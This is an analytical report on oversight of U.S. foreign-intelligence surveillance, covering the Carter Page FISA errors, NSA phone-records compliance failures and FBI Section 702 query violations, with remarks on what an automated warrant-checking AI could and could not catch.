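In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to wiretap Carter Page, an American who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign on foreign policy. The FBI suspected him of working with the Russian government. The court renewed the order in January, April and June of 2017, and a different judge signed each of the four orders.

In December 2019 the Inspector General reported seven significant errors or omissions in the first application and ten more in the renewals. The FBI had left out information from another government agency, which had approved Page as an "operational contact" for several years and had received information from him about his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. A judge who knew this might have seen some of those meetings as more innocent. The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence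 officer. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that cast doubt on important parts of those reports, but the FBI left the contradictions out of the later renewals.

Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency. In 2020, he pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The Inspector General found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the FBI's decision to seek the wiretap, but he found the explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later conceded to the court that the April and June 2017 applications had not established probable cause.

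All four applications, which appear in the statistics as approvals, passed through the Justice Department's lawyers and the senior officials who had to sign them. The case was politically sensitive, so senior officials gave it more attention than most. The judges could not have noticed the missing information by reading more carefully, because the FBI had not given it to them.

A warrant-checking AI would have approved the wiretap too, because the orders were genuine and named Page. It could have discovered the problem only if it had access to the FBI's case files, compared them with the application, and recognized which missing facts mattered.

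### The audit of 29 other applications

Because one notorious case cannot show how often applications are wrong, the Inspector General examined 29 other applications, all concerning U.S. persons, which eight FBI field offices had prepared between October 2014 and September 2019. FBI rules required agents to keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement in an application. These are called Woods files, after the FBI lawyer who devised the procedure.

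The auditors reported their first results in March 2020. The FBI could not find the files for four of the applications. The auditors compared the other 25 with their files and found apparent errors or inadequately supported statements in every one. These 25 applications had about 20 problems each on average, and one had around 65.

The auditors had not yet tried to judge how serious these problems were. Errors include wrong dates, misspelled names, and true statements whose supporting documents are missing from the file. A *material* error is one that could affect the judge's decision, such as misreporting what an informant said about the target. The Justice Department and the FBI then went through all 29 applications and looked elsewhere for the missing support.

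By September 2021, when the Inspector General issued his final report, the Justice Department and the FBI had told the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications. The department considered four of them, or about 2%, material. In its 2020 filings, it said the material errors it had found by then did not undermine the court's findings of probable cause. The Inspector General still counted more than 400 failures to follow the Woods procedures. He also reported that at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications approved between January 2015 and March 2020 had files that were missing in whole or in part.

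These results are much better than the March 2020 figures suggested. Most of the mistakes would not have changed a judge's mind, and the audit did not uncover another case like Page's. But if the four material errors were all in different applications, they affected four of the 29, or about 14%, which is a high rate for sworn statements that only one side can check. The department that submitted the applications also decided which errors were material.

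The sample is too small to rule out a serious problem. If one application in ten did not deserve approval, a random sample of 29 would still contain no bad ones about 5% of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). So even if all 29 applications deserved approval, the true rate of bad orders could be close to 10%. The auditors also chose the applications by judgment rather than at random, which makes any estimate for the whole system even rougher.

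The method was also poor at finding omissions, because the auditors began with the statements in an application and looked for documents to support them. They could catch an agent who had misquoted a report, but they were much less likely to notice a report the agent had left out. An application with a perfect Woods file could therefore still mislead the judge. The worst failures in the Page case were omissions.

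Defenders of advance approval can reply that these errors were at least possible to find and count. To get an order, an FBI agent must swear to specific written claims about a named person. The court keeps its staff lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes, so a judge considering a renewal can see what concerned the first judge. Years later, an auditor can compare the application with the case file and list the differences. The NSA's watch lists in the 1970s left much less to check, because no one had to explain to a judge why a name belonged on them.

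This is a strong reason to require sworn applications, even if judges never denied any. But the errors are found only if somebody looks for them, and outsiders had little chance to do so before 2019. Page's case drew a full investigation because it involved a presidential campaign, but most targets will never get such an investigation.

### What the outside lawyers can do

Congress tried to make the hearings less one-sided after Snowden's disclosures. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2022) distinguishes reforms of surveillance powers from reforms of how the court hears cases. Letting the court appoint an amicus, an outside lawyer or expert, is a reform of the second kind. Congress introduced the present rules on amici in 2015 and extended them to Section 702 submissions in 2024.

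In 2024 no judge used the exceptions that allow the court to proceed without an amicus. The court made seven appointments that year, involving five people, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. At least two of these, ordered in July and December, were for Section 702 submissions. The court received 352 applications that year, not counting Section 702 certifications. Even if all seven appointments had concerned those applications, they would have covered no more than 2% of them.

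An amicus would probably not have caught the errors in the Page applications. Amici work from what the court shows them and do not search the FBI's case files. They can point out that a rule is too loose or that the government has misread a statute, but they have no independent way to learn that an informant has changed his story. Amici are suited to reviewing procedures, and after the Inspector General's 2019 review the court appointed one, the former Justice Department official David Kris, to assess the FBI's plans for making future applications more accurate.

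Amici influenced the court's 2025 review of Section 702. The government uses Section 702 data to help vet foreigners who apply to travel to the United States. The amici warned that a proposed certification for drug trafficking would make more information about Americans available through this vetting. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that the court addressed their concern and that the government responded by further limiting what the NSA could pass on. According to ODNI (2025), the court also appointed amici in the separate yearly renewal to consider how the government's reading of the law on drug trafficking would affect its other procedures.

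Some supporters of Section 702 think the amici were too successful. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) suggests that the limits on travel vetting may be "overkill". For example, if intelligence files connect a traveler to an American drug smuggler, border officials might want the American's name even if it has little value as foreign intelligence. It adds that so much of the system is classified that we can't know whether there are enough facts for a proper debate.

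The 2024 law also lets certain members of Congress, including the party leaders and the senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees, attend the court's proceedings. Each may send up to two staff members on their behalf. The Justice Department's procedures bar observers from taking notes, limit what they may discuss with colleagues, and exclude them from parts of the proceedings that involve "protected information". In November 2025 Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Judiciary Committee, complained about the restrictions in a letter to the attorney general.

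### The refusal of February 2025

On 20 February 2025 the court refused to approve part of the government's plan to use Section 702 against the international drug trade. Congress had made the plan possible in April 2024 by adding drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. That December the government submitted a certification for the new category, along with the rules each agency would follow.

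The court's objection was based on the definition of foreign intelligence, which sets a higher standard for information about U.S. persons. Information about foreigners qualifies if it *relates to* the country's ability to protect itself against a listed threat, but information about a U.S. person must be *necessary to* that ability.

Suppose the NSA is collecting the messages of a drug supplier in Mexico, and one of them shows that a man in Denver bought twenty counterfeit pills. The message relates to international trafficking and could also help a local prosecutor convict the buyer. But the United States can probably protect itself from the supplier without knowing the buyer's name, so his identity may well not meet the higher standard.

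The judge found that the NSA's and CIA's rules did not adequately account for this difference. The rules did not make clear what restrictions, if any, would apply to sharing information about Americans that concerned drugs but was not necessary for protecting the country. The agencies' rules for the other certifications did not spell out the higher standard either, and the court had accepted them. It treated drugs differently because the category was so broad that the NSA and the CIA were far more likely to collect a large amount of information about Americans that did not meet the standard.

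The court approved the certification, the targeting procedures and the FBI's rules. It rejected the NSA's and CIA's rules for searching the data and for handling information about Americans, and gave the government 30 days to fix them. ODNI (2025) accurately said the court rejected them on "narrow grounds", but they were the rules that mattered most to Americans whose messages the agencies would collect, because only the NSA and CIA would search the raw data.

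In March the agencies submitted new rules that stated the higher standard, explained how staff should interpret it, and required staff to give written reasons when they kept or shared information about Americans on the ground that it was necessary. The court approved the rules on 9 April, seven weeks after its refusal. It also ordered the government to report on staff training, to provide quarterly figures on searches for Americans and on the sharing of information about them, and to send the court random samples of the searches, with their written justifications and results.

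The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board see this as part of a history of close review. The judge in this case read the rules carefully and made the government change them, which a rubber stamp would not do. The dispute was also unusually well suited to a court, because the judge could find the defect by comparing the agencies' rules with the statute, without needing facts that only the agencies knew.

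Once the agencies started using the new rules, the court would again need information from the government about whether analysts were obeying them. The random samples should help because they let the judge see what analysts searched for and why, instead of relying on a summary of their compliance. The court's experience with the FBI shows why it might want the samples. For several years, it reapproved surveillance under Section 702 despite the FBI's repeated violations of the search rules.

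The court has continued to raise objections. According to Nextgov's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026), the Justice Department planned to appeal the court's 2026 ruling on the agencies' search tools.

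## The phone records program, where software had to check approvals

From 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the NSA keep a vast collection of Americans' telephone records, provided that analysts searched it only with approved numbers. Software could enforce this rule by checking each number against a list before running the search. For almost three years, the NSA mostly trusted its analysts to follow the rule, while its automated tools broke it every day. In 2009, the NSA installed software that blocked searches using unapproved numbers, which is the closest precedent for a warrant-checking AI.

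### How the NSA approved a number

The executive branch started the program on its own authority after the September 11 attacks. The court first approved it on 24 May 2006 and renewed it about every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]*. Telephone companies sent the NSA daily records of which numbers had called each other, when, and for how long. The records did not include what anyone said. The government relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a law on business records that is separate from Section 702.

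Almost all the records concerned people nobody suspected of anything. Judge Walton later wrote that this would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse the government's request. The court had approved the collection because officials swore they needed all the records to find unknown terrorists, and because the government proposed strict limits on who could search them and how.

The most important limit was a standard called *reasonable articulable suspicion*. Before searching with a number, the NSA needed specific facts suggesting that the number was associated with one of the terrorist groups named in the court's order. Suppose police abroad arrest a member of one of those groups and find a number saved in his phone. An analyst could write that down and ask a senior colleague to approve the number. This standard is easier to meet than probable cause, and no judge had to approve the number.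 Twenty-two officials could give approval, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), as quoted in Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*.

As with individual orders, an American's protected speech could not be the only reason for approval, and the NSA's lawyers had to review each American number. Numbers the court had already approved for wiretapping needed no further approval. The NSA recorded its decisions in a database called the station table, which in January 2009 listed about 27,000 approved numbers and 63,000 unapproved ones.

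*Contact chaining* started from an approved number. The computer found every number that had been in contact with it, then every number in contact with those, up to three steps away. If each telephone had contacted 40 others, with no overlap, three steps would reach 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 = 65,640 numbers, so one mistaken approval could expose the records of many people.

### The alert list

The NSA also kept an alert list of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day a computer compared the list with the incoming records and notified analysts when, for example, a foreign number on the list had been in contact with an American one. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, or 11%, were approved. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) and the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's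 Order* (2009) both give these figures. The agency's review, NSA (2009), gives a separate count of the other 15,900.

The software checked for approval too late, after a number had already produced a match. The computer could then start chaining automatically from an approved number, while an unapproved one triggered an alert to an analyst, who had to establish reasonable suspicion before going further. The Justice Department told the court that none of the 275 reports the NSA had sent to other agencies came from a chain that started with an unapproved number. In one case, a supervisor had approved the number only after it set off an alert.

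However, comparing a number with the records was a way of searching them, and the court had allowed searches only for approved numbers. Suppose the engineer in Ohio had called a cousin abroad whose number was on the list but not approved. An NSA analyst could have learned of the call even though no one had found grounds for suspicion. Until January 2008 the alert would have hidden the engineer's number, but after that the NSA let analysts see it.

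The NSA had first told the court in August 2006 that every number on the alert list met the standard, and it repeated the claim in every later report up to December 2008. The totals it reported were also wrong, because it had counted the approved numbers in the station table instead of the numbers on the alert list.

### Why the lawyers and engineers missed it

The court's orders restricted access to "archived data". At the NSA, this phrase normally meant records already stored in the databases that analysts used. The staff who designed the alert list concluded that the rule did not apply to records as they arrived.

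On 25 May 2006, the day after the court's first order, the NSA's lawyers were asked to approve written procedures for the program. A close reading would have shown that the list included unapproved numbers. The lawyers agreed to the procedures and stressed that analysts needed an approved number before they searched the archive. Walton later wrote that interpreting his court's orders to cover only archived records "strains credulity". Under that interpretation, the NSA could have avoided the rule by searching the records before archiving them, since it decided when to archive them.

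That August an NSA lawyer drafted the first description of the list for the court and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the draft. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, later explained that the draft's reviewers had understood its terms differently, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. In its review, the NSA also blamed a lack of shared understanding among its analysts, engineers, lawyers and compliance staff.

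The engineers had built software that followed the rule as they understood it, but their specification was wrong. Testing the software against that specification would not have revealed the mistake, so someone had to compare the software with the court's order.

Justice Department lawyers had been checking samples of the NSA's approvals for three years and had never found a bad one. These checks could not reveal the problem with the alert list, because it involved numbers that nobody had approved. The lawyers learned how the list worked at a briefing on 9 January 2009. They emailed the NSA that day to confirm that they had understood correctly, and notified the court on 15 January.

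The first repair failed. On 16 January the NSA changed the software to delete any alert from an unapproved number, and it started building a list of approved numbers only. It then loaded the wrong list. That list included about 600 American numbers that the station table showed as approved, although the NSA's lawyers had never reviewed them, and 46 of these produced alerts. The NSA shut down the whole process on 24 January.

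### What Judge Walton ordered

On 28 January the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) asked who in the executive branch had known about the unapproved numbers. Judge Walton also asked whether he should punish anyone for contempt or refer the matter to investigators. The Justice Department replied that nobody had meant to disobey or mislead the court.

The government had reported another problem in October 2008. Over five days that April, 31 analysts had searched the records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without knowing which database they were searching. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that they had to switch on access to the restricted records and acknowledge that they were doing so. One analyst failed to install the new version and searched with five more unapproved numbers.

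In December 2008 and January 2009, two analysts made the same mistake even though the new software was in use. Walton wrote in his order that they used 280 unapproved numbers, while the NSA reported in its review that three analysts used 14 numbers over a slightly longer period. The Justice Department describes the 280 as queries, which may explain the difference, because an analyst can run many queries with one number. Asking analysts to confirm what they were doing had not been enough to stop them.

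On 18 February the NSA discovered that a second automated tool had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006, according to the *Notification of Compliance Incident* (2009) that the Department of Justice filed with the court. The tool showed analysts how many contacts a number had and when the first and last calls took place, but not the contacts' numbers. Because it combined the restricted records with data from other sources, analysts could not tell that they were using records covered by the court's order.

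The NSA installed new technical safeguards on 20 February, and the government argued that the court did not need to do anything more. Walton disagreed and would not accept new software as proof that the problem was solved. In his order of 2 March, he wrote that the limits on access had "never functioned effectively" and that the earlier software change had not prevented further violations. He also cited another case in which an NSA filter against excessive collection had not worked since its site began operating the previous July.

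Walton let the NSA keep collecting records because officials insisted that the program was vital, but he barred analysts from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved the request. The only exception was for an imminent threat to life, when the NSA could search first but had to explain the search to the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Before the court would consider restoring normal access, the government had to swear that it had tested its technical fixes and shown that they worked.

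Walton also wanted better evidence that the program was useful. The government had cited three preliminary FBI investigations that began with tips from the records, but he did not think opening a preliminary investigation was particularly significant.

The court approved its first batch of numbers on 17 March, fifteen days after the order. The government also had to prepare its requests in that time, so we can't tell how long the judges needed. By late June, the NSA's audits had found no further violations in its analysts' searches under the new arrangement.

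### What the software block did and did not prevent

The NSA called its block the Emphatic Access Restriction. When an analyst tried to start a chain in the main database, the software looked up the number and stopped the attempt unless the number was marked as approved. Staff tested the block by running searches and examining the logs.

The software required a separate approval for each phone number. Previously, once the NSA had approved one of a suspect's numbers, analysts had treated his other numbers as approved too, a practice the NSA had not fully described to the court.

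The table shows what protected the records after the NSA installed the block, according to its review.

| How someone might reach the records | Protection |
|---|---|
| An analyst starts a chain in the main database | The block refuses unapproved numbers |
| An automated tool searches the main database | The NSA withdraws the digital certificate that let such tools in |
| An analyst looks up individual calls in a second database | A pop-up reminder, training and audits |
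| An analyst follows a chain beyond three steps | Training and supervision, while the NSA tests a software limit |
| Other analysts read the results of earlier searches | None from the block; the NSA starts restricting access in June 2009 |

The second database was outside the system where the NSA had installed the block. Compliance staff did not know it existed until January 2009, so they had never audited it. When they did, they found no improper searches, which is reassuring about the analysts, but the software would not have stopped one.

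The block also depended on the accuracy of the station table. Before February 2009 the NSA had marked about 3,000 American numbers as approved without the required legal review. A mistake in one bulk upload added roughly 1,000 of them, and the NSA took six days to correct it. The NSA had fixed all these entries by the time it installed the block. If it hadn't, the software would have let every one through, because it checked only whether a number was marked as approved.

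The block also did not control what happened to the results. Only about 20 analysts could search the records, but they routinely shared results with colleagues, and more than a thousand people at the NSA worked on counterterrorism. About 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center also had access to a database containing search results. The NSA removed the link to the database in mid-2008, but anyone who had kept the web address could still get in until June 2009.

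The block was too strict in one respect. The court allowed a small team of technicians to search with unapproved numbers to check that the companies' records were in the right format. The block also stopped these searches, and the NSA warned that badly formatted data might get into the system as a result. The agency began testing a bypass for the team. An AI that refused every search without an approval would cause the same problem, and any exception would have to be narrow enough that other analysts could not use it.

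The NSA had to examine 248 parts of its system against 93 requirements to find all these problems. In August, the U.S. government's *Report of the US* (2009) confirmed that the alert list was still shut down. The NSA demonstrated its controls to the court on 1 September, according to its *Business Records FISA Presentation for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2009). Homan and Kincaid (2014) note that the agency had to report several more cases of mishandled data that month.

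### Approval by the court in 2014

The court later allowed NSA officials to approve numbers again. In 2012 it also approved an automated search system, which emptywheel's *Ancient History* describes, drawing on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2014 report. Analysts no longer had to search with one number at a time. The system could run the three-step chains from every approved number and put the results in a "corporate store", where the NSA could combine them with other intelligence.

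If the NSA had used 100 approved numbers, and each chain reached 65,640 others without overlap, the store would have received more than 6.5 million numbers. Every search would have passed the software's check, because every chain began with an approved number. Even a check that worked perfectly might therefore do little to limit how many people's records analysts could see.

After Snowden revealed the program, the Board concluded that Section 215 did not authorize it. In 2014 the government and the court changed the rules so that the court had to approve each number before the NSA searched with it, except in an emergency. They also shortened the chains from three steps to two. In the example where each telephone has 40 contacts, this would cut how many numbers the NSA could reach from one approved number from 65,640 to 1,640.

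After the change, a judge instead of an NSA official decided whether the facts were suspicious enough to approve a number. This made the approvals more independent, but the judge still relied on the NSA for the facts and on its software to reject unapproved numbers. Court approval would not have prevented the alert list violation, because the alert list software compared numbers with the incoming records without requiring approval first.

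### The 2015 replacement and the deleted records

Congress ended the bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. The telephone companies kept their own records, and the NSA could obtain only those connected to a number the court had approved, though it could still follow contacts up to two steps from that number. The NSA no longer had to hold everyone's records and rely on software to keep analysts out of most of them.

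The new program failed at a different point, in the companies' answers. Suppose the court approved a suspect's number and a company was supposed to return the numbers he had called. If its answer wrongly included the engineer's number, the NSA could ask for her contacts in the second step. The NSA would then receive the records of someone with no connection to the suspect, even though the court's approval was genuine and the first request was correct.

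FCW's *'Technical irregularities' plagued contact chaining at NSA* (2019) reports that the NSA acquired hundreds of millions of records without authority. Ben Huebner, ODNI's civil liberties chief, said that bad data from the companies had irrevocably tainted the chaining process. Checking the starting number could not prevent this, because the errors were in the data the companies sent back.

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had acquired under the program since 2015. It said it was "infeasible to identify and isolate properly produced data", according to OODA Loop's *NSA deletes years of call records, says it exceeded legal limit* (2018). The deletion therefore included records the NSA was entitled to keep. OODA Loop also pointed out that it might conflict with court orders to preserve evidence for privacy lawsuits.

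The program did not last, even after the NSA started again with an empty database. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cites a further notice to the court about a compliance incident in March 2019. That August, the Director of National Intelligence told senators that the NSA had suspended the program and deleted its records. The Board's chairman wrote in *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* that the NSA had also decommissioned the equipment it used to gather them.

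The program had produced little by then. Setzer (2020) says in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA* that 15 intelligence reports had cited the call records, only two of them gave the FBI new information, and the program led to one significant investigation in four years.

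## How the FBI came to run improper searches

Software could enforce the NSA's phone records rule because a number was either approved or it wasn't. The rule for searching raw Section 702 data requires judgment, because an FBI agent has to consider before each search whether the facts make that search likely to produce foreign intelligence. From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers found more and more searches that failed this test, and by 2022 they had counted hundreds of thousands. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court repeatedly criticized the FBI. It refused to approve the FBI's rules once, in 2018, but approved them every time after that.

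### What a proper search requires

The FBI's rules now divide the query standard into three parts, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). The table shows how each part applies to the agent's search for the engineer in Ohio.

| Part of the standard | A search that passes | A search that fails |
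|---|---|---|
| Authorized purpose: the agent is looking for foreign intelligence | The agent wants to know which parts the businessman asked the engineer for | The agent is curious about the engineer because she has applied to rent his apartment |
| Specific facts: the agent has a reason to expect this search to find it | Shipping records show that she sent a restricted valve to one of the businessman's companies | The agent searches for everyone at her firm because foreign buyers might want what it makes |
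| Proper limits: the search avoids bringing back unrelated messages | The agent searches for her full email address | The agent searches for her surname alone and gets messages about strangers |

A search has to meet all three parts of the standard. Most of the improper searches described below failed because the agent lacked specific facts. For example, an agent about to recruit an informant has good reason to wonder whether the man has dangerous contacts abroad, but may not search raw Section 702 data to find out unless something suggests that he does. The standard therefore rules out routine background checks, but many FBI staff used the data for them. Until April 2024 the FBI could also search for evidence of a crime, but an agent still needed a reason to expect to find it.

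Whether a search is proper depends on what the agent knew before running it, regardless of whether it exposes a spy or finds nothing. In one dispute, the FBI defended a search by citing intelligence that the person who ran it had not relied on, and the court did not accept the defense.

Before the government rewrote the FBI's rules, they did not state these three parts. The parts came from the government's own explanation of the standard to the judges, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court pointed out in its *Order In Response to Querying Violations* (2021). The written rule for Section 702 required only that a search be "reasonably likely to retrieve" foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The FBI's rules for data collected under individual orders were even vaguer, although the government told the court that practically the same standard applied.

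The word "likely" is especially easy to misapply when an agent searches for many people at once. Suppose an agent has a list of 16,000 names, and one person in 2,000 has messages of intelligence value in the data. The chance that the list produces at least one useful message is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^16,000, or more than 99.9%, but the chance for each name is only 0.05%. The agent could truthfully say that the list was likely to produce intelligence, even though almost every search on it would be unjustified. The standard applies to each name separately, but Justice Department reviewers found FBI staff relying on one reason for a whole group.

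### One search box for many databases

FBI staff often ran searches in the Data Integration and Visualization System, which held many datasets and could search them all at once. Until the summer of 2021, both this system and the FBI's main system for searching surveillance data included raw Section 702 data unless the user opted out. An agent checking whether a robbery witness appeared in old case files could type in her name and search the Section 702 data without meaning to.

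Witnesses told the Inspector General that the designers of this default wanted to reduce the chance that staff would miss a warning of an attack. But the default also led some staff to break the rules without knowing they had searched the restricted data, much as NSA analysts had done with the phone records in 2008.

The FBI also kept poor records. Before it changed its systems in response to the court's 2018 ruling, staff did not have to write down why they were searching for an American. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center already required a written reason. The FBI's records also did not distinguish Americans' names from foreigners'. A reviewer who came across a suspicious search months later would have had to find the agent and rely on his memory of the reason for it.

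Batch jobs multiplied the mistakes by letting a user run many searches as one action under one justification. An agent who misunderstood the rule could break it thousands of times in an afternoon. Entering each name separately might have given the agent time to reconsider.

After the 2018 ruling, the FBI introduced systems that asked users to label each search term as an American's, presumed to be an American's, or neither. For the first two labels, the system hid the contents of any Section 702 messages until the user gave a reason. If the user chose the third label by mistake, this safeguard didn't apply. In 2021 reviewers found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches, many from large batch jobs. In over 90% of the mislabeled searches, the user had failed to mark an American's name as American. An AI that took the user's word for whether a name was American would have the same weakness.

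Users who did label a term correctly could write their own reason for the search or choose one from a menu, such as that the person was the subject of an investigation. Choosing from the menu didn't require them to give any facts. The court had imagined a more demanding rule, under which users would write a sentence that began "This query is reasonably likely to return foreign-intelligence information" and continued with "because".

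### The refusal of 2018

In the program's early years, Justice Department reviewers found no significant problems with the FBI's searches. The number of violations began to climb in about 2016, and many came from what the reviewers called "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. According to emptywheel's *How Twelve Years of Warning and Six Years of Plodding Reform*, Judge Rosemary Collyer approved an expansion of searches for Americans in 2017 without appointing an amicus.

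On 27 March 2018 the government sent the court the separate search rules that Congress had just begun to require, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case. Lawfare reports that the court objected to several of them in July and that the government submitted revisions.

Judge James Boasberg's ruling of 18 October 2018 shows how heavily the FBI used the data. In 2017 the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used about 7,500 terms to search the contents of Section 702 messages for information about Americans. The FBI ran about 3.1 million searches on just one of its systems. That figure includes searches about foreigners, and the FBI could not tell the judge how many were about Americans.

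Boasberg also described particular violations, including one in March 2017, when the FBI went against its lawyers' advice and searched for more than 70,000 email addresses, telephone numbers and similar identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and computer systems. The FBI had an obvious interest in knowing whether any of these people were in touch with foreign spies, but it did not have specific facts to justify searching for that many identifiers.

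Boasberg approved part of the government's submission but rejected the FBI's rules for searching and handling the data. He found that the FBI's practices posed "a serious risk of unwarranted intrusion" into the private communications of many Americans. Because of the repeated violations, he could not find that the rules, as the FBI applied them, complied with the statute or the Fourth Amendment. He also ruled that the FBI had to record which search terms belonged to Americans.

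The amici had suggested that FBI staff write down their reasons for searching for information about an American before reading the results. Boasberg thought this would remind agents of their training and give reviewers a record to check. He did not ask for a judge, or even a supervisor, to approve the search.

The government appealed to the Court of Review. The appeal raised two questions, according to the decision on FindLaw: whether the law required separate records for Americans, and whether the FBI's rules satisfied the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In July 2019 the court agreed with Boasberg about the records and did not decide the second question. The government then rewrote the rules to require both the records and the written reasons, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved them on 4 September 2019.

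More than seventeen months had passed since the government first submitted the rules. The refusal had forced the FBI to accept better ones, but collection had continued throughout, and so had the FBI's search practice, which the judge had found unconstitutional.

### More violations and more approvals

In August 2019, a few weeks before the court approved the new rules, the FBI searched Section 702 data for about 16,000 people. The public version of the court's account conceals who they were. Justice Department reviewers found that the searches were proper for only seven of them, because those seven had ties to an investigation. The FBI insisted it was entitled to search for all 16,000.

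In its opinion of 6 December 2019, the court called the FBI's position "unsupportable" and said violations still appeared to be widespread. It approved the rules anyway, because the FBI was only beginning to require written reasons across its systems and the judge could not yet know whether the requirement would work.

In its next opinion, on 18 November 2020, the court found that the failures were "more pervasive than was previously believed". In one case, reported by Newsmax, an FBI specialist doing background checks had run 124 searches of raw Section 702 data. The people he searched for included volunteers for the FBI's "Citizens Academy", workers who needed to enter a field office to make repairs, and people who had come to the FBI to offer tips or report being victims of a crime.

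The court again approved the rules. Most of the violations dated from before the FBI had finished changing its systems and training its staff. Since then, the pandemic had severely limited the Justice Department's ability to check on the FBI, so the court had little evidence of whether the changes were working.

By September 2021 the court knew the violations had continued. The table shows some of the searches the court discussed in its order that month. Parts of the descriptions are secret.

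| People the FBI searched for | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Victims, relatives, witnesses and suspects in homicide reports | Late 2016 to early 2020 | A "regular practice" |
| People scheduled to visit an undisclosed place or organization | January to June 2020 | 697 searches |
| Defense contractors with security clearances | June 2020 | At least 790 contractors |
| Employees the FBI might want to recruit as sources | June 2020 | 330 searches |
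| People thought to be of "particular interest" to an undisclosed party | 11 to 15 June 2020 | 656 searches |
| People arrested during civil unrest and protests | 19 June 2020 | 133 people |

Staff had also searched for variations of the names of two political activist groups involved in organized protests.

The Inspector General's review of Section 702 searches lists the batch search for 133 protesters among the violations. According to the court's order, however, the FBI ran it against data collected under individual orders and under the law on business records. Most of the other searches in the table used such data, although the FBI also searched Section 702 data for some visitors and for people named in homicide reports. These searches were still violations, because the same standard applied. They show that the FBI had a problem with searching raw surveillance data of every kind, including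 data collected on individual targets with a judge's approval.

The FBI defended several of these searches. It argued that searching for homicide victims was reasonably likely to produce evidence of a crime because they were homicide victims. It said much the same about the protesters, who had been arrested and so were presumably suspected of a crime. By this reasoning, an agent could search for anyone who had suffered a crime or been accused of one. The FBI also said the search for protesters might produce foreign intelligence, because someone had been sending Americans messages protesting violence against African Americans, hoping the recipients would spread them.

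The court rejected these arguments. It was most worried that the government was "of two minds" about the standard and that the FBI's reading was "unreasonably lenient". More training would not help much if the FBI taught its staff the wrong rule, and a reminder that they were searching restricted data would not stop people who meant to search it. The court ordered the government to explain how it would ensure the FBI applied the standard properly.

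### The 278,000 searches

Judge Rudolph Contreras reviewed the program next, in an opinion dated 21 April 2022 that the government released on 19 May 2023. The opinion refers to more than 278,000 improper searches, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. Some articles published in 2026 wrongly attribute this number to the court's March 2026 ruling.

The figure covers searches of raw data collected under FISA, so some may not have involved Section 702. It counts searches rather than people, and one person may have several email addresses and phone numbers. It also doesn't show how many searches returned a message or how many messages agents read. The FBI receives Section 702 data from only a few percent of targets, and most Americans never write to any of those targets, so many of the searches probably found nothing. That limits the harm, but only by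 luck, because the agents had no proper grounds for searching.

An analyst ran one batch job on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to justify a search. That is about one in 2,400, almost the same proportion as in the 2019 batch of 16,000 people. In both cases, the FBI treated a little real information about a few people as grounds for searching for thousands.

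Other staff searched for people suspected of taking part in the attack on the U.S. Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Inspector General also cites these searches, and searches for members of Congress, as lacking specific facts to support them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticizes these searches, also points to 467 searches concerning defense contractors, though nothing specific indicated that foreign adversaries were targeting the companies.

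Contreras called the problems "persistent and widespread", National Review reported, but he let the program continue for another year because of changes the FBI had made in 2021 and 2022. According to ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection*, the court found that the FBI's rules, as implemented, satisfied FISA and the Fourth Amendment, partly because of better training and oversight. Contreras warned that if the violations continued, the court might substantially limit how many FBI staff could access the data.

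He did not have to carry out the threat. In his opinion of 11 April 2023, he found that the FBI was doing better but still making serious mistakes. In June 2022 an analyst had searched for the last names of a U.S. senator and a state senator. The analyst had information that a foreign intelligence service was targeting them, but Justice Department reviewers found that the searches did not meet the standard. In October 2022 another employee had searched for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about alleged civil rights violations by a local police chief. All these searches came after the FBI had retrained its staff and started asking them to explain their reasons in their own words.

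### Confusion, bad design and misuse

The Inspector General's account suggests that the violations occurred mainly because many staff misunderstood the standard and because the search systems made mistakes easy to commit and hard to notice.

Bad design is the more forgivable cause and the easier to correct. The agent looking up the robbery witness did not want Section 702 data and might never have opened it. A different default would have prevented the violation even if he knew nothing about surveillance law. Batch jobs were also a design problem, but a better design could only have limited the damage, because someone still had to believe that it was proper to search for all 19,000 donors.

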